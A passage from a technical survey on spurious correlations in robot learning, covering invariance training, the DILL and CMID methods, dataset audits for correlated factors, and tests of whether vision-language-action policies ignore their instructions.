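In the crossing example both uncertainties are 1 bit, so at most 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 bits survive. They also answer the opposite question. A representation that keeps everything about the right action must reveal at least I(S;Y) bits about the label, which comes to 0.53 bits here. The two results, together with the error bound, show how the loss grows as the signal becomes a better guide:

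| How often colour agrees with the right action | Best accuracy if Z hides colour | Bits about the right action if Z hides colour | Least bits about colour if Z keeps the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

So wrongly labelling a factor as irrelevant does the most damage when the factor is most useful. In the last row, where there is no officer, the colour alone determines the right action, so hiding the colour also hides the right action.

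The best invariant encoder for the third row conveys its 0.2 bits by emitting "wait", "cross" or nothing. It emits the right action at every crossing with an officer and at an equal number of ordinary crossings, chosen so that each message comes from red and green equally often. The robot then acts correctly at 20% of crossings and guesses at the other 80%, where it is right half the time, so its accuracy is 20% + 40% = 60%. To balance its messages like this, the encoder has to use the colour it is hiding. A real network may well not find such a contrived solution, so 60% is an upper limit and the actual accuracy could be lower.

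The robot also loses information about the officer. In these recordings the officer waves the robot across only on red and stops it only on green, so the adversary can predict the colour from the gesture. The penalty then falls on the gesture as well, although nobody labelled it as irrelevant. A wrong label can damage any factor that helps to predict the mislabelled one.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous quantities, in terms of variance. If the right approach speed has a correlation of 0.8 with the road's grip, and someone labels grip a nuisance, the representation may be built so that it doesn't help predict the average grip at all. Such a representation loses at least 0.8² = 64% of the explainable variation in speed.

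Most training runs use a moderate λ and stop somewhere between full accuracy and full invariance. Zhao and colleagues show that mixing two encoders at random reaches any point on the straight line between their results, so an encoder below the line joining the two extremes reveals more about S than its accuracy requires. They turn this into a numerical check that an engineer can run on a trained network. The check does not detect a wrong label because it treats any loss of information about S as a gain, so the encoder that leaves the robot with 0.2 bits passes.

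Sadeghi and colleagues calculate a nearly exact curve between the extremes for a broad family of encoders, assuming that low-dimensional summaries of the data are roughly normally distributed. They score each direction in the data by what it reveals about Y, weighted by 1 − λ, minus what it reveals about S, weighted by λ. The best encoder drops the directions with negative scores, so it keeps fewer features as λ grows. A feature such as signal colour, which reveals a lot about both, is dropped once λ is large enough. They also confirm that there is no trade-off when S and Y are nearly independent.

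### Penalising dependence only under a condition

Fairness researchers have proposed a weaker requirement called accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups instead of equal decisions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) observes that this does not rule out a perfect predictor. A robot that makes no errors at red or green lights satisfies it, even though it waits far more often at red.

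Under a stronger condition, training penalises I(Z;S|Y) instead of I(Z;S), so the penalty applies only among examples with the same correct action. A representation that contains only the correct action now incurs no penalty, because at every crossing where the robot should wait, the representation is the same for red and green. In the officer example, the best accuracy returns to 100%.

If an engineer adds this penalty while keeping the old one, the 0.2 bits are lost and accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that a score which is independent of the group, both overall and among cases with the same outcome, carries no information about the outcome if the groups' rates differ. The proof splits the overall difference between the groups into three parts: the difference among cases with Y = 1, the difference among cases with Y = 0, and p₁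 − p₀ multiplied by the score's power to separate the outcomes. If the overall difference and the first two parts are all zero, the third part must be zero. At the crossing, p₁ − p₀ is 0.8, so the score's power to separate waiting from crossing must be zero.

The conditional penalty also has limits when used alone. It does no harm in the officer example only because the camera shows everything that decides the action. If the officer stands out of view, the robot has only the signal to go on, and following it would be right 90% of the time. But a representation that follows the signal differs between red and green even among crossings with the same right action, so the penalty rules it out. Fully enforcing the penalty leaves the robot right only 50% of the time. Even where the penalty is harmless, a representation reduced to the right action is only policy-sufficient, and may contain too little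 information for an agent that is still learning the values of its actions, as with the two depots.

In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) aim to learn a disentangled representation even when factors are correlated in training, without using factor labels or known right actions. Requiring the features to be fully independent fails when factors are correlated, as with the aggressive drivers and their green cars. The paper's method, CMID, requires only that a feature carry no information about the others once its own past and the agent's past actions are known. Conditioning on the past accounts for correlations that may come from how the episode began or what the agent has done since. In theory this should include the whole history of the episode, but in practice they use only the previous time step.

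CMID enforces the condition with another adversarial network. It takes a representation, keeps one feature, and replaces the others with their values from another moment when the kept feature's previous value and the previous action were similar. A discriminator learns to tell these composites from the originals. Training adjusts the encoder until the discriminator can't, which happens when the kept feature has no remaining link to the others.

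The researchers tested CMID on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Each task used two bodies that needed different policies, such as a narrow cart with a long pole and a wide cart with a short one. During training, the first body was blue 95% of the time and green 5%, and the second had the opposite proportions. The researchers then reversed the colours. Averaged over the tasks, adding CMID to an existing algorithm raised the return immediately after the correlation changed by 77%. Returns during training rose too, probably because an agent that relies on colour chooses the wrong policy in the 5% of exceptions. On the cart task, a version that penalised dependence without the condition did worse both in training and after the reversal. When tested on that task in 216 colours they had never seen, agents had an average return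 of 692 with CMID and 220 without it.

CMID increased running time by 67%, and Dunion and colleagues tested it only on correlations with colour. They suggest that moving backgrounds, whose correlations last over many steps, may require a longer history. CMID's main advantage for a mislabelled factor is that, like other disentangling methods, it doesn't train the encoder to discard anything. But colour never affected the right action in these tasks, so the results don't show that CMID would preserve a colour the agent needed.

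### Labelling only what the agent needs

Another response is to have people label only the factors that matter for the intended tasks. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee and colleagues (2020) show people two images and ask, for example, in which one the door is open wider or the robot is closer to it. These questions are easy to answer because nobody has to measure an angle or a distance. Training on the answers produces a representation with a separate feature for each labelled factor. The agent then practises by setting itself goals in those features, such as a particular door angle, and rewards itself for getting close.

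In the experiments, a simulated arm pushed objects, picked them up or opened a door, while extra objects and changes in lighting and colour complicated the images. About 1,024 comparisons, drawn from just 256 or 512 images, were generally enough for good performance on every task. Lighting and the position of the robot's hand did not matter to the tasks, and the method still outperformed an unsupervised method when Lee and colleagues left out the labels for them, so nobody had to declare those factors irrelevant.

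Some wrong labels do little harm. When 5% of the labels were flipped at random, the features correlated with the true factors at around 0.8, and when 10% were flipped, at about 0.6 to 0.7. A factor that varies little in the images is harder to learn. In the pick-up task, the object was on the ground in about 80% of images and in the gripper in the rest. With 1,024 comparisons, the feature for its height reached a correlation of only 0.69, compared with 0.94 for its horizontal position. In a trial with real photographs of five blocks, the correlations were roughly 0.5 to 0.75.

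This approach makes a forgotten factor less dangerous. A factor missing from the list is left out of the agent's practice goals, but it still appears in the camera image that the policy receives. Lee and colleagues expect the agent to take longer to learn some tasks in that case. They regard a spurious factor in the dataset as more serious, because the agent may be "blinded" to parts of the world. Someone also has to know which factors to ask about, which Lee and colleagues accept may take expertise. For the delivery robot, that person would need to come up with the kind of list described above, including sirens and ice.

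### A robot policy that learns to ignore lighting and viewpoint

In September 2026 invariance training reached VLAs in an elaborate form. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, call their method DILL. It has no adversary. In place of a factor label, it has a list of ways to alter a video clip that the researchers assume should not affect the task:

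- changes of viewpoint, including crops and lens distortion
- new backgrounds, lighting and colours
- differences between cameras, such as sensor noise and colour response
- blur, compression, weather effects and other degradation.

The first stage trains two encoders on altered clips of robots at work. The task encoder learns to give the same output for one clip altered in two ways, and different outputs for different clips. The domain encoder learns to group clips by alteration, regardless of what the robot is doing. A further penalty discourages correlation between the two outputs.

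In the second stage, the policy receives the current image and the instruction and learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few moments of video, a prediction called the "lookahead". The policy also computes a summary of the present, and training penalises any correlation between this summary and the domain encoder's output. The policy chooses its actions using only the lookahead and the summary.

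The first stage avoids one of the problems described above because the program itself applies the alterations at random to the same clips. Within this training, the viewpoint therefore carries no information about the task. The gap in the error bound is then zero, and removing the viewpoint need not remove task information.

Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, five of which the policy saw only from the left during training and five only from the right. When they swapped the viewpoints, an ordinary VLA never completed the instructed task, and in 73% of attempts it did a task it had seen from that viewpoint instead. DILL completed the instructed task in 58% of attempts and did one it had seen from that viewpoint in 5%. Under the original pairings, however, DILL succeeded in 66% of attempts, while a policy with the same architecture and the same altered videos but no invariance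 objective succeeded in 82%.

The broader test was LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes of LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark. The table gives success rates for DILL, the matched policy without the invariance objective, and OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest outside baseline.

| Condition | DILL | Matched policy | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 81.6% | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| Camera changes | 68.4% | 39.3% | 10.4% |
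| Lighting changes | 69.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| Background changes | 70.0% | 50.5% | 93.6% |
| Sensor noise | 68.7% | 6.3% | 49.9% |
| Average of the four changes | 69.1% | 38.2% | 57.7% |

DILL and the matched policy score the same on the original scenes, but DILL scores 31 points higher on the altered ones, so the invariance objective adds a great deal that more varied video alone does not. Invariance can't explain why DILL trails OpenVLA-OFT on the original scenes, since the matched policy trails it by the same amount.

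LIBERO-Plus has three other kinds of change, and DILL does worse than OpenVLA-OFT on all of them. It scores 21.4% against 38.7% when the robot starts in a different position, 55.1% against 69.9% when objects move, and 2.9% against 70.5% when the wording of the instruction changes. On the official total, OpenVLA-OFT leads by 55.8% to 50.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the language score to poor generalisation over instructions, which the method was not designed to improve. They don't give a language score for the matched policy, so it is unclear whether the invariance objective contributed.

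### What DILL might discard

The LIBERO-Plus conditions reward a policy for ignoring lighting, background and noise, and none of them requires the robot to respond to these things. For a similar reason, colour jitter looked harmless on a simulated benchmark, and the harm showed only when the arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball.

Kim and colleagues faced a choice of that kind with DILL. They trained policies on a real robot arm to go to red targets seen from the left and blue targets seen from the right, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. DILL followed the command in 80.2% of trials and the ordinary VLA in 29.7%. The alterations included colour changes, yet the DILL policy could still tell red from blue.

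The likely reason is the same as in the two-ball example. The policy receives the image and the instruction together, and the lookahead only has to encode what the arm will do next. A video of an arm reaching left looks different from a video of one reaching right, whatever the colours, so the lookahead can still encode the choice as motion even if it loses the colour.

The lookahead can carry a factor's effect if the factor changes the robot's visible movements within the next few moments. This suggests that the tasks at risk are those where a factor matters without changing those movements. A wet cup, for example, may need a firmer grip, but a firm grip looks much like a loose one on video. Similarly, a robot told to switch on a lamp has to recognise that the lamp is on, and the clearest sign may be that the room is brighter. But DILL's task encoder learns to give the same output for a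 bright and a dim version of a clip. Each alteration stays constant throughout a clip, so the encoder might still register the moment when the lamp comes on, but a lamp that was on from the start is harder to recognise.

Measurements of the trained network fit this concern. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the viewpoint, the lighting or the sensor noise from the numbers that determine the action. The probes were right 64.4% of the time for the ordinary VLA and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% by chance. A more powerful probe might find more, but a policy that needed to know the lighting level would have little information about it.

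Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern can be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another, and that overly strong invariance may suppress information the robot could use. They recommend that future methods decide what to suppress according to context. Until then, an engineer can compare the list of alterations with the list of needed factors before training. Weather effects are only image damage for a tabletop arm, but they are needed factors for the delivery robot, because rain and snow are often the only visible warning of a slippery road.

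## Checking a dataset for factors that vary together

Recorded data can contain a link between viewpoint and task, unlike the clips that DILL alters at random. If one team films mostly red signals from the left of the crossing and another films mostly green ones from the right, camera angle and signal colour vary together. An engineer can check for links like this before training.

If the dataset has factor labels, the simplest check is to tabulate how many recordings show each combination of a needed factor and a nuisance factor. An empty cell is a combination the learner will never see, such as a red signal filmed from the right. Mutual information summarizes the table in one number. It should compare the nuisance factor with the needed factor rather than with the right action, because a needed factor may have no correlation with the right action, as in the two-ball task.

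Two factors can appear linked by chance in a small dataset. With ten tasks, ten camera views and 200 recordings, the estimated mutual information between task and view is roughly 0.3 bits even if they are unrelated. Shuffling the view labels and recalculating shows how much of the estimate is due to chance.

### Diversity and disparity in a pool of robot datasets

Large robot datasets often lack labels for lighting, background or viewpoint, so researchers compare features that a pretrained network extracts from the images. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues did this for 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million episodes (recorded attempts at a task) from many laboratories. Several teams have used this selection to train robot policies.

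They took only the first image of each episode, since later images usually differ little from it. Two vision networks turned the image into a list of numbers, and a third network did the same for the written instruction. They scaled every list to length 1 and defined the diversity of a sub-dataset as

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²),

where d is the distance between two examples drawn at random from the sub-dataset. The exponential is a similarity score, equal to 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. The number t sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. At t = 20, which the researchers used for their main comparison, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.82 and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.007.

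Diversity is roughly the number of distinct images in a sub-dataset. A sub-dataset that repeats a single image has a diversity of 1. One with four equally common and very different images has a diversity of about 4, because two random draws match a quarter of the time.

Disparity uses the same similarity score, but the two examples come from different sub-datasets. It is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of sub-datasets, so it is high when the sub-datasets have little in common.

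Xing and colleagues compared the robot data with datasets used to train vision and vision-language models, such as ImageNet and COCO, and found that the robot sub-datasets were much less diverse in both images and instructions. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset whose creators aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Most of the sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks. The pool had 182,158 tasks, but only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs shared any task.

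The result for disparity depended on t. The robot sub-datasets were closer together than the vision datasets when t was low, so that even loosely similar images counted, but further apart when t was high and only near-matches counted. According to the researchers, this is because robot laboratories mostly film indoor tabletops, which look broadly alike, but two laboratories almost never produce nearly the same image. They measure fragmentation as disparity divided by diversity, which is high when each sub-dataset is a tight cluster far from the others.

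The researchers also plotted the image features in two dimensions, where the robot sub-datasets formed separate clusters and the vision datasets overlapped. But overlap in such a plot is weak evidence that datasets are alike. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes a network trained to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. So vision datasets can be told apart too, and robot data differ from them in degree.

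An engineer can train the same kind of classifier as a quick check on pooled data. If it can easily identify which laboratory the data came from, a policy could too. But the classifier may be relying on something trivial, since *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) points out that image resolution can reveal which dataset an image came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) notes that the method works only by comparing several datasets, so it cannot audit a single dataset.

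A single sub-dataset can also be fragmented. Xing and colleagues give three examples from the pool:

- In Language Table, the images form clusters because the lighting changed now and then. The tasks did not change with it, so there is no shortcut to learn.
- In Berkeley Autolab UR5, people moved about in the background during recording, and the changes in background coincided with changes of task.
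- CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks.

Clusters alone are therefore no proof of a problem. The engineer has to check whether the tasks differ from one cluster to the next.

Measuring the diversity of images and instructions separately cannot show whether they vary together. Suppose a dataset has two equally common views and two equally common tasks. The views have a diversity of about 2, and so do the tasks, whether each view appears with only one task or with both. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, criticise separate measurement for similar reasons. They gave each of 21 robot datasets a single score based on the first, middle and last images of every episode.

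A score for whole episodes can distinguish two combinations of view and task from four, but a low score might only mean that the dataset has few views or few tasks. If the factors are linked, their combinations vary less than the separate factors would allow. Mutual information, I(u;v) = H(u) + H(v) − H(u,v), measures this shortfall. In the example, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit if each view has its own task, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits if all four combinations are equally common.

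### How separate sub-datasets create a spurious correlation

Pooling data from several laboratories can link two factors that are unrelated within each laboratory's data. Xing and colleagues measure the link between a needed factor u, such as the task, and a nuisance factor v, such as the camera view, with normalised mutual information, 2 × I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)). It is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

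Their main result concerns a pool of two equally large sub-datasets. It assumes that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, and that the two sub-datasets have no task and no view in common. The derivation has three steps:

1. The view reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, and so does the task. Nothing else connects them, so I(u;v) is exactly 1 bit.
2. The uncertainty about the task is 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, plus the average uncertainty within the two sub-datasets. The same holds for the view.
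3. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, two for the task and two for the view. Then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and the normalised value is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one view and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally likely views and four equally likely tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is one third.

The mutual information between view and task is 1 bit in both cases, so more diversity weakens the link only in relative terms. The view determines the task in the smaller pool, but in the larger one it only narrows eight tasks to four, so a policy has to use the instruction to choose among them. The policy can still use the view to rule out the other four, and it will then fail when asked for one of them from that view.

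Overlap between sub-datasets weakens the link between view and task. Suppose there are two sub-datasets, each with its own view and two equally common tasks. If all four tasks are different, the mutual information between view and task is 1 bit and the normalised value is 0.67. If the sub-datasets share one task, these fall to 0.5 bits and 0.4, because the shared task is recorded from both views. The researchers later used this principle to repair a real robot's dataset, adding a task filmed from both views.

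For overlapping sub-datasets, Xing and colleagues give an upper limit of (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K). K is the sum of four proportions, two from each sub-dataset. These are the proportion of its recordings whose task also occurs in the other sub-dataset, and the proportion whose view also occurs there. In the example, K is 1 and C is 2, so the limit is 0.6, which is above the true value of 0.4. When the sub-datasets overlap completely, K is 4 and the limit is 0.

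This limit can be wrong. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two views and two tasks, but 90% of the recordings in the first have view A and 90% have task A, while 90% of those in the second have view B and 90% have task B. K is 4, so the formula gives 0, but the true normalised value is 0.32. The proof works if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition the researchers do not state. An audit therefore has to compare how often each combination occurs, because a few recordings of every combination can leave most of the correlation in place.

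The assumption that factors are independent within each sub-dataset is also doubtful. The researchers consider it approximately true because laboratories record under controlled conditions, but it does not hold in their own examples from Berkeley and CMU. When it fails, the link between factors in the pooled data can be stronger than 4 / (C + 4).

They also suspect that the distance between sub-datasets matters even without overlap. In a simple linear model that starts with zero weights, doubling the distance between the two groups of views roughly doubles the first training step for the view's weight, so the model initially relies more on whichever factor differs more between the groups. In Open X-Embodiment, the instructions of different sub-datasets are closer together than their images, which may help explain why policies trained on the pool rely more on images than on instructions. The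 linear model is only an illustration, since a VLA is far from linear.

### The viewpoint experiments

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, using ten tasks in which a simulated robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, and the instruction states where. Each half of a training set had its own range of camera views and its own set of bowl positions. They recorded 200 demonstrations per task and then tested the policies with the views swapped.

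The researchers trained three models. Diffusion Policy takes images but no instruction as input, MiniVLA is a small VLA trained only on these data, and π0 is a larger VLA already trained on large robot datasets. Human raters watched every test and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

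All three models relied less on the shortcut when each half had a wider range of views or when the gap between the two ranges was smaller. They went from no successes in the new combinations to some. The models abandoned the shortcut first and succeeded only after a further change in the data, so tracking only the success rate would miss the early improvement. More bowl positions also helped the two VLAs but did not reduce the shortcut in Diffusion Policy, probably because it receives no instruction specifying what matters. The settings differed between models, so the results do not show which model is most robust.

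In one experiment, MiniVLA's success in new combinations fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10 but each task had its own viewpoint. The formulas are consistent with this result, whereas a count of viewpoints would make the 10-viewpoint dataset seem five times as diverse. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two views, the view gives 1 bit of information about the task and the normalised value is 0.46. With one view per task, it gives 3.3 bits and the normalised value is 1.

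The same data can affect models very differently. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues repeated the viewpoint test with two tasks and a wider range of VLAs (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026). They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The table shows averages over three training runs with the largest difference in viewpoint.

| Model | Success with the original pairings | Success with the views swapped | Shortcuts with the views swapped |
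|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA-V1 uses a different vision-language model from SmolVLA, and its shortcut rate varied widely between training runs. A data audit can show that a shortcut is available, but it cannot predict these differences, because whether a policy takes the shortcut also depends on the model. SmolVLA had a 0% shortcut rate but still failed nine times out of ten when the views changed.

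### When the image gives away the instruction

A VLA can distinguish tasks by reading its instruction, but it may have little need to during training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a robot recording has many images and only one instruction. They assume that most images nearly determine the instruction. If a drawer is in view, for example, the task is probably to open or close it.

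This assumption limits how much a policy can gain by reading. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded action:

1. Imitation training rewards a policy for giving the recorded action a high probability. The lowest average loss a policy can reach is H(a|v,ℓ) if it uses both inputs, and H(a|v) if it uses only the image.
2. The difference between these two losses is the mutual information between action and instruction once the image is known: I(a;ℓ|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ).
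3. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also equals H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a).
4. An instruction cannot have negative uncertainty, so H(ℓ|v,a) is at least 0. The difference is therefore at most H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the image.

Suppose 5% of scenes allow two equally likely instructions and the rest allow only one. The uncertainty about the instruction is 1 bit in the ambiguous scenes and 0 in the others, so a vision-only policy loses at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. It would choose the wrong task in half of the ambiguous scenes, or 2.5% of all scenes. In a kitchen where every scene allows both tasks, the same policy would be wrong half the time.

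The 5% can also be part of a single recording. In an episode of 200 images, the task may be unclear for the first ten, until the arm has visibly started towards one object. After that, a policy can continue the movement without using the instruction. The instruction then matters in only 5% of the images, although those are the ones in which the robot decides what to do.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *APT* that training favours the vision-only solution because it is simpler, especially when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random values. The bound shows that ignoring the instruction carries little penalty, but it does not prove this further claim. The viewpoint results fit the argument only partly, since π0 had already learned to produce actions and still used the shortcut almost every time.

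To estimate H(ℓ|v), an engineer can train a classifier to predict the instruction from the first image of an episode, then test it on held-out episodes. With enough test data, its average cross-entropy loss in bits is at least H(ℓ|v), so a low loss shows that the image nearly determines the instruction. A high loss is less informative, because a better classifier might predict the instruction more accurately from the same images.

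A more direct version of the check is to train a whole policy with the instructions hidden. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which derives the same bound, did this with the four standard sets of LIBERO tasks.

| LIBERO task set | Policy with instructions | Policy without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

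In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene has only one task. Goal has ten tasks, several of which use the same scene, so 9.8% is about what a policy would achieve by picking a task at random. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark, the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the policy with instructions. High scores on tasks that a policy can do without instructions are not evidence that it uses them, and tests of trained models confirm that many do not.

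Lian and colleagues see the same weakness in two varied collections of real robot recordings, where the policy without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13 and the full policy reached 0.08. The first loss is more than 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions carry a useful amount of information in those collections, though Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

### Repeated wording and decisions that never vary

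An audit of the instructions alone can miss factors that vary together. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each of five robot datasets were distinct. RT-1, a widely used set of kitchen recordings, has more than 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are distinct, and they use only 49 different words. In ALFRED, a household dataset whose creators put more emphasis on language, about 80% were distinct.

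How often instructions repeat in a dataset is a poor measure of whether an agent needs to read them. An agent can ignore a thousand different instructions if each has its own scene, because the scene already identifies the instruction, but it has to read even two if they occur equally often in the same scene. Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the text, without checking it against the images or movements.

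Their count of how often each verb appears with each object is more useful for finding factors that vary together. In the RT-1 dataset, the robot is often told to pick up a banana but never to move one, and "knock" appears mostly with can-shaped objects. If a noun always comes with the same verb, a policy can ignore the verb. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) calls the result noun lock-in. For example, a policy that has only picked up a bowl may grasp it when asked to push it.

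Liu and colleagues also describe a fault that no correlation check can detect. In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper, so the policy may lift even when it has grasped nothing. Because the decision to lift never varies in the data, its entropy is 0, and so is its mutual information with every other factor. Unrelated factors also have mutual information of 0, so a correlation check can't distinguish this fault from a harmless pair. More successful demonstrations leave the mutual information at 0. Only recordings of the other outcome, such as reopening an empty gripper, can change it.

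### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with constants, because they make every later number look reassuring. The remaining checks need progressively more computation.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count the values of each factor and each decision | Anything that never or hardly ever varies | Links between factors |
| Tabulate needed factors against nuisance factors, with frequencies | Missing or lopsided combinations | Links that involve three or more factors |
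| Measure diversity and disparity, then compare the tasks in each cluster of images | Splits by laboratory, scene or recording date that nobody labelled | Differences that the pretrained networks do not register |
| Guess the instruction from the first image | Scenes in which a policy has no need to read | Shortcuts that do not replace the instruction |

Tables that compare two factors at a time can miss a strong link among three. Suppose the signal is red in every recording from a rainy day or a dry evening, and green in every recording from a dry day or a rainy evening. If all four conditions are equally common, neither rain nor the time of day alone carries any information about the colour, but together they determine it. Checking every group of three factors soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of recordings.

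None of the checks covers a factor that is absent from both the labels and the features. Xing and colleagues could not measure the variety of object positions or possible grasps, although these are needed factors, because labelling them at that scale is too difficult. They also did not identify the specific correlations that policies trained on the whole pool rely on. For the delivery robot, features taken from camera images do not capture the sound of a siren. Using only the first image of each recording also leaves out anything that happens later. If the robot had a loose wheel during the week when the engineers filmed most of the red signals, its video would shake slightly more at red than at green. A policy that sees several frames at a time could learn to wait when the picture shakes, and nobody would have thought to include a column for the wheel.

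## Testing whether a robot policy ignores its instructions

An engineer has to test a trained policy to find out whether it takes a shortcut that its data allow. When a robot follows written commands, the command is the easiest to test of the factors its policy should use, because the tester only has to type a different one. A tester can remove an input, put two inputs in conflict, decode a factor from the representation, or alter the network's internal activity and watch what the robot does.

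Removing an input or creating a conflict usually requires only a way to run the policy. Decoding also requires labelled examples and access to the network's internals. Altering the internal activity tends to require the most computation, since it can take a separate run for every layer.

### Removing the instruction

One way to remove the instruction is to train a second policy that never receives one, but this requires another full training run. In the comparison by Lian and colleagues on 24 RoboCasa tasks, described earlier, such a policy came within 3.2 percentage points of one that received instructions.

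Such a small gap means the benchmark is weak, and it also can't show much benefit from a method that makes policies rely more on their instructions. A useful benchmark needs scenes that allow several tasks, like those in LIBERO's Goal set.

In another pilot experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without instructions on two varied collections of real robot recordings, then tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. The policy without instructions fitted the recordings fairly well but almost never succeeded in the simulator. They conclude that it had relied on visual details, such as lighting or background, that changed in the simulator. The policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so it did not rely on vision alone.

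The proposed remedy, LangForce, adds 64 tokens to the network's input. Tokens are the units a network processes, such as parts of words or patches of an image. The part of the network that produces movements receives input only from these extra tokens. Each token in this network can use information only from earlier ones, so the extra tokens can use only the image if they come before the instruction, but both the image and the instruction if they come after it. Training uses both orders, but the trained robot always places the instruction before the extra tokens.

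Training also includes a term meant to reward actions that depend on the instruction. It comes from an identity in which v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes once the instruction is known, and the right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. If the image alone makes the instruction "open the drawer" 50% likely and the movement makes it certain, the value is 1 bit. If the image already makes the instruction certain, the value is 0.

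The training program only approximates this. In place of the action, it uses the extra tokens, computed in the order that gives them no access to the instruction. Those tokens depend only on the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image doesn't. The term may still help the tokens capture useful clues from the image, but the identity doesn't explain why it would help.

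LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone contributed 2.3 points of that 11.3-point gain. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, and a real arm picking up vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. These scores depend on both reading the instruction and handling objects well, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reading.

An easier way to remove the instruction is to give a trained policy an empty one. A high score shows that the policy can choose the task from the image. A low score is harder to interpret, because the policy's training data may not have included empty instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts at LIBERO's Object tasks without an instruction, although the image identifies each task. The success rate of π0.5, a larger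 VLA, fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. π0.5 seems to need an instruction but not to follow its meaning.

Replacing part of the instruction makes the test more specific. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) swapped the object names for random nouns, or the whole instruction for a random sentence, and counted how often the policy still completed the original task.

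| LIBERO task set, π0.5 | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

On the Object tasks, the object names had almost no effect on performance, even though they specified what to pick up. A tester who tried only the random sentence would have seen a large drop and might have concluded that the policy was following its instructions.

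### Putting the image and the instruction in conflict

A conflict test gives the policy an instruction that differs from what the scene suggests. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 such tasks. Most use familiar LIBERO scenes but name a different target, such as an object that was only part of the background in training. Others add objects that the policy did not see in its LIBERO training.

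They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether it touched the object from the scene's original task, and whether the robot completed either task. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks, empty instruction | Conflict: touched requested object | Conflict: touched original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
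| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
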